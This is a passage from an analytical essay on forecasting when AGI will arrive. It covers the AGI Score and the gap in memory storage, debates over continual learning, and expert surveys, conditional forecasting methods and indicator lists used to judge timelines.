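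The published scores are now out of date. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Sarma and colleagues used the same two scores in April, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) relied on Hendrycks and colleagues' original scores in November. No 2026 model appears to have a published AGI Score. Models have improved since GPT-5, with Epoch AI's capabilities index rising from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But nobody can convert points on that index into points on the AGI Score. A model that still stores nothing between sessions can't get an AGI Score above 90%, however good it is at everything else.

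### From missing abilities to dates

Khoja and Hiscott asked what kind of advance each ability on which GPT-5 lost points would need. The options were ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024, or a paradigm shift on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They concluded that ordinary research and engineering would close every gap except one.

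| Gap | Evidence they gave |
|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% (May 2024) and GPT-5 scored 70.8% (August 2025). People average 88.9%. |
| Intuitive physics | The best models barely beat chance at judging whether a video is physically possible, but general progress may help. |
| Reasoning about new problems | The top models do 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when they get the puzzles in words, so the weakness is probably in vision. |
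| Hearing and speech | A start-up's voice models outperform those of the largest companies, which suggests that the companies have other priorities. |
| Speed | Models get faster and cheaper every year. |
| Working memory | On a test of spatial navigation, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. |
| Memory retrieval | GPT-5 invents answers to more than 30% of questions on a factual test, but Anthropic's models do so far less often. |
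| Memory storage | Models learn nothing after training. This needs a standard breakthrough. |

The evidence is good for some rows and thin for others. If the spatial-reasoning score kept rising by 27 points every 15 months, it would pass the human average by mid-2026. The AGI Score requires 90% on a version of the navigation test, which a model would reach around mid-2027 at the same steady pace. There is no trend to extend for intuitive physics. Khoja and Hiscott wrote only that a large improvement from ordinary engineering would not surprise them, and they acknowledged that researchers such as Yann LeCun expect it to take something more fundamental. Their forecast of a score above 95% could still be right if they are wrong about intuitive physics, which is worth only a fraction of the four points for visual perception.

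The 95% forecast depends on progress in memory storage, because a model with none of those ten points can score at most 90% and needs at least half of them to reach 95%. The evidence in this row is about effort rather than results. Khoja and Hiscott cite three executives: Hassabis called memory a key missing capability, OpenAI's Sam Altman said people want it, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said researchers had many ideas close to existing methods that might work. All three run companies that benefit if people believe progress on memory is likely.

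Khoja's dates, a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, are his personal estimate of when a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95%. The article argues for the kind of advance each gap needs, but it doesn't say how long any gap will take to close, how likely the breakthrough is by any date, or how to combine the separate assessments, so getting from the list to the dates is a matter of judgement.

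The dates imply some of the missing numbers. Since a score of 95% requires progress on memory storage, Khoja must give that progress at least a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and at least 80% by the end of 2030. If he thought the other gaps had an 80% chance of closing by the end of 2028, he would have to give memory storage 62.5%, assuming independence. The dates also imply that if no model scoring 95% appears by the end of 2028, there is a 60% chance that one will appear in the following two years. That is about 37% a year, up from about 20% a year before then. A rising rate makes sense if the breakthrough has to come before the engineering, but Khoja doesn't make that argument.

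Extrapolating in a straight line gives almost the same median. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would reach 95% in September 2028. But memory storage contributed nothing to the rise, so the trend provides no evidence about the one ability that is supposed to need a breakthrough.

In an undated note on a later posting of the article, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him "more confident in the forecast", and he repeated his figures. He did not say which gaps the new models had narrowed or whether they had made any progress on memory.

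### Whether a high score would mean general competence

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that an average can hide a serious weakness. They gave the example of an AI that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia. They recommended publishing the scores for all ten abilities alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, went further and replaced the average with a family of averages that punish weak abilities more or less severely:

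M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and a strong ability can fully make up for a weak one. As p falls, weak abilities count for more. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 scores 58% at p = 1 (Fourati's total is one point higher than the paper's), 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and 0% at p = −1. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

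The general point is sound, but these numbers are fragile. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one in a million, and GPT-5's 16% depends on that choice. Replacing them with one in a thousand would give about 31%. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning benchmark, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. That is weak support, because there is no reason for percentages on two unrelated scales to match.

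Fourati's method shows how much a model's overall score depends on its weakest ability. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score alone from 0% to 30% would add only 3 points to its ordinary average but would lift its geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

The choice of average changes how far from AGI the models of 2025 looked, but it hardly affects Khoja's forecast because it makes little difference to what counts as reaching AGI. If nine abilities were at 100% and one at 50%, the ordinary average would be 95%, the geometric mean 93% and the harshest of Fourati's averages 91%. These are close because no ability can be very weak when the total is that high.

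The tasks that earn the ten points for memory storage matter more. Three points are for exact recall, three for the gist of stories, films and events, and four for associations, such as putting names to faces. One of those four is for following a user's preferences and another is for learning a procedure. A model with full marks for the other nine abilities could reach 96% by remembering lists and stories, without learning a procedure or a preference. It would pass Khoja's threshold but be unable to get better at its job, which is what Patel wants from an AI employee.

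The definition also leaves out long projects. Planning is worth one point, based on benchmarks such as arranging a trip and stacking blocks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd contrasts GPT-5's score of 57% with leading models' failures on tasks that take several days and on skills such as original research and running a company. This would not trouble Hendrycks and colleagues, who say their score measures a mind and does not directly predict how many jobs AI will automate. But many people who read "AGI by 2028" are thinking about job automation.

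Ten good scores would be strong evidence of general competence in a human, because the people whose data the theory is based on also had the ordinary abilities that nobody thought to test. An AI with the same scores may lack those abilities. The list is also open to dispute. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes its own taxonomy of human cognition for the same purpose, and a forecaster who started from it might find different gaps.

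### Long contexts in place of memory

Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which a strong ability masks a weak one. Their main example is the context window, the text that a model can use at once. A user can paste in months of notes or a whole codebase, and the model will act as though it remembers them for the rest of the session. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this expensive and inefficient, and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Their other example is retrieval, in which a program searches a database and adds what it finds to the context. They accept that a separate memory module might count as real memory if it kept adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's responses.

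Amodei disagrees that long contexts are only a stopgap. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that models do learn from what is in the context, though less deeply and for a shorter time than people learn on the job. He estimated that a person would take days or weeks to read a million tokens. He described lengthening contexts as an engineering problem in which companies have to train models on longer texts and then find enough memory on their chips to run them.

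If a person reads and thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day, six months on the job come to roughly 7 million tokens. Several models could take in 1 to 2 million by early 2026, so context windows would have to become four to seven times longer to hold that much, and longer still if the job involved video. That is a much smaller increase than the 64-fold growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo, from 2,000 tokens to 128,000. But Patel told Amodei that progress had since slowed, and that people find models get worse at using a context as it fills up. Amodei replied that the decline may happen when companies train on short texts and then sell longer windows. Neither cited measurements, and a longer window would not by itself show that a model can use what is in it.

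### What Patel and Amodei expected

Patel made continual learning the best-known obstacle to AGI with his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated their work five out of ten. He complained less about the quality than about having no way to improve it. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

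He doubted two obvious remedies. A model can write a summary of each session for the next one to read, but he had seen a coding assistant undo an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. Companies can also train a model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, but someone has to build practice problems for each small part of a job. He saw no obvious way to add human-like learning to existing models. His median estimate for when they would have it was still 2032, seven years away, based loosely on how much had changed in the seven years since GPT-1 came out.

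Greenblatt thought that Patel had overstated the difference between human and machine learning. He suggested that people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but they are improving in both respects. If so, continual learning might arrive gradually, without a breakthrough.

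Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* also notes that AI companies were paying for specially built practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel, and argues that this would be pointless if a machine that learned like a person were close. *What are we scaling?* (2025), a summary of the podcast version, gives his estimate that human-level continual learning will take another five to ten years. The argument is weaker than it seems, because a company might expect such a learner within three years and still teach its models Excel, since customers will pay for that in the meantime.

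Anthropic's researchers were more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from early 2026, Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas expected continual learning to be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Amodei gave a later, less definite timeline in the February interview, where he saw a good chance that Anthropic would solve it within "the next year or two", or by early 2028.

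Amodei also doubted that AGI needs continual learning. He thought that broad training and in-context learning might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would get most of the way there even if they weren't. His evidence was programming, where Anthropic's users rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel answered that programming is a special case, because the codebase is a written record of what earlier workers learned. Amodei thought this supported his view, since a model can read the codebase instead of spending six months on the job. They disagree about how much of an experienced worker's knowledge is written down where a model can read it. To do a video editor's job, Amodei suggested, an AI could study past interviews, the edit history and audience reactions, and ask the staff questions. He guessed there was a 50%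 chance that an AI would match an editor with six months' experience within one to three years, and was at least 95% sure that one would within ten.

On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI that equals the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He changed his forecast because AI had advanced so quickly in fields where a computer can check the answers, not because continual learning had been solved. He concluded that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that automated research would then fit many years of progress into one.

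Patel still has the same complaint about the models themselves. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that they still lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. His new position is close to what Kokotajlo told him in 2025, that AI would first automate research and the research would then produce continual learning. Patel's date moved even though the condition in his original forecast had not been met, so a reader who watched only for that condition would have had no reason to expect the change.

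### How researchers are trying to solve it

When a language model is released, its developers stop changing its weights. If they simply kept training it on new material, the new learning would overwrite the old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known about it for more than 35 years. The brain seems to avoid it by using two systems. The hippocampus quickly stores new memories in largely separate groups of cells, while the neocortex changes slowly.

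Transformer describes several workarounds that companies already use. They can mix old training data with the new, which reduces forgetting but makes each update more expensive. They can freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). Each set takes about as much storage as a short phone video, so keeping many of them is practical, but LoRA suits small adjustments better than new skills. They can also leave the weights unchanged and have the model keep notes. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up earlier chats in a separate database.

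More ambitious designs let part of the model keep learning. Google's Titans, from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a frozen main model. The memory network updates its own weights whenever the input is surprising. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a model fast layers that adapt immediately and slow layers that preserve older knowledge. A test model, HOPE, beat standard Transformers on several benchmarks, but it had only 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth of the estimated size of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its tests also measured how well it kept old knowledge, and did not show that it could learn new skills in real use.

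Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that it would be enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that it was no breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". He thought a system that learned as people do would also have to gather its own training data from whatever it came across and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more hopeful about forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast with his former student, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backprop algorithm. He and Javed have started a company to build agents that learn continuously from experience, and Sutton thinks language models are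 only about a quarter of intelligence.

Others think continual learning needs no special solution. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks larger systems with more context will become indistinguishable from human learners. If he is right, Khoja and Hiscott put this gap in the wrong category, and AGI could come without the breakthrough they thought it needed.

Companies have also begun to shorten the time between updates. Akimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, reports that xAI launched a test version of Grok 4.2 in February with "rapid learning" and weekly improvement cycles, but without benchmark results. This resembles an early stage in the AI 2027 scenario, in which a fictional company adds a round of training every week, and later every day, until a more elegant method replaces it. However, improving a model every week for all users is different from having it learn a particular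 user's job.

A working method for continual learning might not reach customers quickly. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that if a model keeps learning after release, the safety tests done beforehand may no longer be valid. A company that takes this seriously would have to find a way to keep testing the model, which would lengthen the delay between the research result and its effects.

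### Whether anyone has solved it

The answer in December 2026 depends on the resolution criterion, and three reasonable criteria give different answers.

| Criterion | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A product recalls facts and preferences from earlier sessions, by any method | Met by early 2026 at the latest |
| A model earns at least half of the AGI Score's points for memory storage | Probably not met; no published result |
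| An AI video editor passes Patel's six-month test | Not met |

By the loosest criterion, note-taking counts as continual learning, so the problem has already been solved, and no one has traced much effect on the world to it. A forecaster who had predicted AGI within five years of this kind of memory would now have a deadline of early 2031 or before, which few would want to commit to. Searchable notes fit Patel's description of a broken early version.

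Whether a model meets the AGI Score's criterion depends on what counts as an outside tool. If the product's own notes count as one, the grader has to turn them off, and a model with frozen weights must score zero because it has nowhere to keep new information. If the notes count as part of the system, some 2026 products might earn several points, perhaps enough to pass. The rules give internet search as an example of an outside tool but don't settle whether notes are one. On the strict reading, the breakthrough in Khoja's forecast is still to come, and his median date is now only about two years away. If he still gives a 50% chance by the end of 2028, he must think the yearly chance has risen from about 20% to about 28%, because more than a year has passed without the breakthrough. On the lenient reading, ordinary engineering did what he and Hiscott thought would take a breakthrough, and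 he would have reason to move his dates earlier.

Patel's criterion is the hardest of the three to meet and the closest to what employers want. His remarks in November suggest that no system meets it. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), by the consultancy Forrester, supports this. Forrester declared in September that OpenAI's Astra model met its definition of the first stage of AGI, but conceded that current models don't adapt to a person's preferences over months. Douglas's prediction for 2026 will almost certainly fail by this criterion and by the strict version of the second. Amodei's guess of one to three years has until early 2029. Kokotajlo's 2025 median for continual learning was the end of 2028, while the AI Futures Project notes that the AI 2027 story has it happening in early 2027, and neither date has passed.

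Under this criterion, an AI editor that started work today could not pass before June 2027, and forecasters who wait for a clear result will learn of the solution at least half a year late. If Patel is now right about automated research, that delay could be a large part of the time between the solution and AGI.

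## What experts and forecasters say when asked about subproblems

In the forecasts so far, forecasters mostly chose the subproblems themselves. Other researchers have asked larger and more varied groups what AI still lacks, or when it will reach a given level of ability. Very few have asked the same people both questions and how their answers are connected, as a conditional forecast requires.

### Canaries

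In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone propose a method for finding early warnings of major advances in AI. They thought surveys that ask for dates were a poor source of such warnings, because a date doesn't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. In their method, researchers first interview experts about the limitations of current AI. They then bring experts together to draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from one ability to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely. Finally, they pick out the abilities with the most outgoing arrows, which Cremer and Whittlestone call "canaries" because progress on one of them suggests that many other advances may follow.

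Cremer and Whittlestone tried out the first step by interviewing 25 people. Fourteen worked in machine learning or computer science. The others were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, and one specialist each in animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. The interviewers asked what deep learning, the method behind today's language models, would never be able to do, and which of its limitations other people overlooked. Experts can answer such questions from daily experience. Nobody is trained to describe a route to human-level AI, so the interviewers didn't ask for one. The drawback of their approach is that experts name the faults of the current method, and some obstacles may become visible only after researchers have fixed those.

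Cremer and Whittlestone defined the target, high-level machine intelligence, as matching an average adult on the mental abilities that economically relevant tasks require. A footnote sets a much higher standard, doing every task better than human workers, so it is unclear how good a system must be at each ability.

The interviews produced 34 milestones. Some are narrow, such as grammar, answering questions about a picture, and object permanence (knowing that a thing still exists when out of sight). Others are as broad as common sense, causal reasoning and conscious perception. Cremer and Whittlestone kept each interviewee's own terms and warn that several milestones may describe the same problem. For example, "continual learning" and "learning from dynamic data" have almost the same definition. This overlap would make the list a very bad cascade. Even if each milestone had a 95% chance of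 being reached by some date, multiplying all 34 as if they were independent would give 17%.

One part of the graph centres on flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve, reuse and revise. An arrow leads into it from compact representations, since a system has to compress raw experience into something more abstract before it can store much of it. Five arrows lead out:

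- A system with flexible memory can reinterpret old data when new information arrives.
- It can learn from a changing stream of data, because it can correct what it has already stored.
- It can learn continually, for the same reason.
- It can act sensibly where rewards come long after the actions that earned them, because it remembers the actions.
- It can draw analogies, by retrieving an earlier case and comparing it with the present one.

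In the graph, compact representations therefore lead to flexible memory, which leads to continual learning. If the graph is right, people waiting for continual learning, such as Patel, could look for an earlier sign of it in how well AI systems store and revise knowledge.

The other canary in the 2020 paper is symbol-like representation, in which a system breaks what it perceives into separate, reusable parts. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) added a third, the ability to reason about unseen things such as intentions.

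Cremer and Whittlestone, not the experts, drew the graph, and they call it one of many possible maps. They warn that machine-learning researchers may overrate their own specialities, that outsiders may not know what current systems can do, and that a large and varied group might never agree on one graph. New research could also split a milestone into parts or reveal new arrows, which would change the canaries. A good map might also speed up AI by showing researchers what to work on.

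Later events suggest that the graph's arrows rule out very little. In the graph, symbol-like representation leads to both mathematical reasoning and flexible memory. Language models have since proved new theorems, but they still store nothing new in their weights after training. This doesn't contradict the graph, because an arrow means only that one ability helps with another. A reader in 2020 therefore could not have learned from the graph that mathematics would come so far ahead of memory.

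AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* reports on a newer set of expert interviews, about the barriers to AI that could automate most cognitive labour. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

### From a graph to a timeline

Cremer and Whittlestone's graph has no dates, and they suggest adding timescales in future work. Timescales matter because a canary is of little use as a warning if the other milestones follow within weeks.

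To turn the graph into a timeline, a forecaster would need a range of dates for each milestone with no arrow leading into it, and a range of delays for each arrow. Where several arrows meet, the forecaster would also have to specify whether the next ability requires all of the earlier ones or just one. The graph doesn't show which of the 34 milestones AGI requires, and it doesn't include a delay after the last milestone or an allowance for anything the interviewees missed.

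Once dates are added, the canaries might not be the milestones that matter most. Suppose compact representations arrive in 2027, flexible memory takes two more years, and the five abilities that follow take one, one, two, three and six years. The last of them arrives in 2035. Flexible memory has the most arrows, but it adds only two years to that date, while the slowest ability adds six. The 2021 paper partly allows for this by also counting a milestone as a canary if it is the only way to reach a very important one.

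### What large surveys imply about the lag

Large surveys contain many dates but much less information about what has to happen first. The best known is Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers published in a journal in 2025. It is the source of the two medians that Sarma and colleagues cite, 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour.

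Together, the two answers seem to imply a lag of 69 years. That is hard to believe, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The lag should be close to zero. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to think about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

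The wording of the questions is a better explanation for the difference. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, so hardly anyone compared the two dates. Before giving a date, those asked about occupations had to estimate when machines could do several particular jobs and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest cases first may well have led them to give later dates.

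The implied lag is also unstable. In the previous year's survey, the medians were 2060 and 2164, 104 years apart. A real forecast of the lag would be unlikely to fall by 35 years in one year while the forecast for the first event moved by only 13, so the 69-year figure is unsuitable for a conditional forecast.

An older survey is more useful here because it asked the same people about several levels of one scale. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about five levels of transformative AI. The median respondent thought AI could already do about 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for and would be able to do 60% within ten years. The median forecast gave an even chance that AI would be able to do 90% of these tasks within 25 years (by 2043), and the same chance of 99% within 50 years (by 2068).

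So the respondents expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as everything before it, which is close to a forecast of a long lag. If they were right, someone who measured progress by the share of tasks automated would spend decades thinking AGI was near before it came. The forecasts are old, and people at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the two general conferences.

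### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and others. The panel also includes superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute asks members of the public the same questions.

The panel's newest AGI forecast dates from April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system still counts if it costs up to five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. The question resolves when more than half of the panel's members agree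 that such a system exists.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. The institute then asked for the year, on the assumption that it does happen, and the median answer was 2050. That is not the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, because the 20% chance of no AGI this century is missing from it. Multiplying each figure by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

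| By the end of | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The panel also forecast a nearer milestone, based on the time horizon that METR measures. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups' forecasts imply a gap of about 20 years between this milestone and AGI, although nobody asked them about the gap directly. Kokotajlo expects the whole path to AGI to take a few years. He and the panel disagree much less about when AI will reach the software milestone than about how long AGI will take after that.

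Progress already looks faster than the near-term forecasts. Experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Another forecast milestone arrived sooner than most of the panel expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. The median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those who gave low figures named a missing subproblem, writing that a solution would need deep conceptual breakthroughs or entirely new kinds of AI. In November 2026, mathematicians had a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems.

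Respondents who thought such a proof required a new kind of AI now have reason to doubt their list of subproblems. But whether the forecast for 2027 was wrong may depend on whether the question requires the prize to be awarded. If it does, a proof from November 2026 comes too late, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Many respondents gave low figures for this reason.

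The panel has also answered questions about subproblems directly. In the same survey, the institute listed possible cognitive limitations of AI and asked what share of the panel's experts would still call each one serious at the end of 2030. In 2026 it asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. These questions come close to a conditional forecast, but the first is about the panel's future opinion, and the 2026 highlights give only a single overall date for AGI. That date doesn't show how much earlier an expert would expect AGI if one of the limitations disappeared.

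### Choosing questions with conditional trees

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published a method for building conditional trees. Forecasters start from a distant outcome and look for earlier questions whose answers would change their probability of it. They put the most informative question at the top. Each possible answer leads to a branch, where they look for the best next question.

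An informative question needs two qualities. The answer must make a large difference to the final forecast, and it must be uncertain. In this invented example, a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance and considers three questions:

| Question | Chance of yes | AGI by 2035 if yes | AGI by 2035 if no | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI video editor pass Patel's six-month test by the end of 2028? | 40% | 61% | 26% | 16.8 points |
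| Will an AI pass Hassabis's Einstein Test by the end of 2028? | 5% | 80% | 37.9% | 4.0 points |
| Will the best score on a popular benchmark rise by five points next year? | 90% | 41% | 31% | 1.8 points |

The last column gives the average size of the change in the forecast, with each possible change weighted by its probability. For the first question, a yes raises the forecast by 21 points and a no lowers it by 14, so the average is 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 14, or 16.8 points. A yes to the second question would change the forecast most, but it is so unlikely that the question's average is less than a quarter of the first's.

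The first question would go at the top of the tree. If an AI passes Patel's test, the best next question might be how much it costs to run. If none does, it might be whether AI is speeding up AI research. Two forecasters who disagree could both fill in the table and see which answer would bring their forecasts closest together.

The published study was about risk from AI, not when AGI will arrive. The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. A small group of superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

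That is a big improvement, but it only concerns how far forecasters expect to change their minds, and they could be wrong about which events deserve a large update. Nobody appears to have published a tree like this for the date of AGI, although the method would only need a different final question.

METR has worked with the institute on a related problem. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study on how to interpret tests of AI's ability to do AI research, and on where experts disagree most. Two people can accept the same test result and still draw very different conclusions about whether AI progress will speed up, so more testing alone would not resolve the disagreement.

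### Questions on forecasting platforms

Metaculus lets its members forecast an outcome twice, once assuming that an earlier event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. A pair of forecasts on AGI by 2035, with and without a solution to continual learning by 2028, would give two of the numbers in the table above. But no prominent live question on Metaculus or similar platforms seems to link a named research problem to AGI. The closest is the question by casens, which starts from weak AGI and ends with superintelligence.

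The lack of such questions has practical causes. Someone has to write a resolution criterion for the research problem as well as for AGI. If the condition for one half of the pair isn't met, the platform cancels that half, and the people who forecast it get no score. Questions about AGI may also stay open for decades. Sarma and colleagues point out that long waits discourage traders on prediction markets, whose money is tied up until the answer is known.

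Conditional pairs would make changes in forecasts easier to interpret. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. With pairs on several subproblems, an outsider could see how much of the change came from forecasters expecting faster progress on each subproblem, and how much came from them believing that AGI needs fewer of the subproblems solved.

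### RAND's advice

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI before AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones that are 6 to 24 months away. The organisers would use standard wording and keep separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. They would then give more weight to the forecasters who did well when combining longer-term predictions.

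The recommendation has two weaknesses, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge both. Skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting AGI, and nobody has worked out how much weight a forecaster's benchmark record should give their AGI forecast. The tournaments also take long enough that, if AGI is two years away, it will arrive at about the same time as the first good set of results.

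The milestones would also feed into the triggers for reassessment that Sarma and colleagues want governments to adopt. The researchers match each indicator to a disputed question. The share of AI research done by AI bears on whether progress will accelerate. Scores on reasoning tests that resist memorisation bear on whether current methods are enough, and productivity statistics bear on how fast AI spreads through the economy. They argue that security agencies should respond as soon as a dangerous ability exists, while employment policy can usually wait for visible effects on jobs.

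They advise against letting these indicators trigger policies automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single result changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what it means when AI crosses one.

The caution is understandable, but it makes a trigger much weaker, because an agency that has promised only to reassess can do so every time and change nothing. Conditional probabilities are a middle option between promising to reassess and committing to a policy. An agency could write down beforehand that it would raise its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2035 from 40% to 61% if a certain event occurred. If the event then occurred and the estimate stayed at 40%, the agency would have to explain why.

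### Newman's indicators

At the start of 2025, Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, published a list of signs that could indicate how soon AGI will arrive. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), he describes the slowest and the fastest future he could argue for, then looks for observable differences between them. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs.

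In the slow scenario, AI keeps improving at self-contained problems with clear answers, such as mathematics, but struggles with the other parts of most jobs. Further progress needs breakthroughs that come only once every few years, and AI at most doubles the speed of the researchers looking for them. By 2035, AI is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but the world has not changed drastically.

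In the fast scenario, AI generates its own training data and takes over more and more of AI research. Several breakthroughs follow, probably including continual learning and a way for AI to keep and revise its own notes. Even in this scenario, Newman could not imagine AGI before the end of 2028. He counted one major breakthrough in the two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3 model and thought AGI needed several more, so he reasoned that it would take at least twice as long, or four years.

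He thought the most important sign was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to see it. His list therefore consists of signs that the public can observe. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026, so the list can now be checked:

| Sign of the fast path | December 2026 |
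|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving and clearly surpass people on very hard tests | Yes in mathematics |
| The same training methods work on tasks without clear right answers | Disputed |
| Agents stay on course for hours in open settings, and no barrier to longer projects appears | Yes for much software work, less clear elsewhere |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Yes |
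| At least one fundamentally new technique a year, preferably for continual learning | No human-like continual learning; other advances may count |

Other signs on the list are harder to judge from outside, such as whether AI is now hard to trick and whether it adapts to a workplace as a new employee would. Overall, the record fits the fast scenario better than the slow one, in which agents still disappoint people well after 2030. But the signs that have clearly appeared mostly involve tasks with checkable answers, and impressive results on those tasks were possible even in the slow scenario.

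Newman anticipated such a mixed record. He wrote that AI's speed and breadth of knowledge might make up for one or two remaining weaknesses, but that slow progress on several signs would be strong evidence that AGI was not close. He didn't attach probabilities to the signs, so readers who agree on every row of the table can still disagree about how far to move their dates. Suppose a reader gave the fast scenario a 30% chance in early 2025. If they think this record is three times as likely under the fast scenario as under the slow one, they should now give the fast scenario 56%. If they think it is only one and a half times as likely, they should give it 39%.

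## Why the right list of subproblems is hard to draw up

Newman's signs, the canaries and the cascades all start from someone's list of what AI lacks. Well-informed people draw up different lists, and experiments on human judgement show that the length and wording of a list affect the probabilities people assign to it.

### Five lists compared

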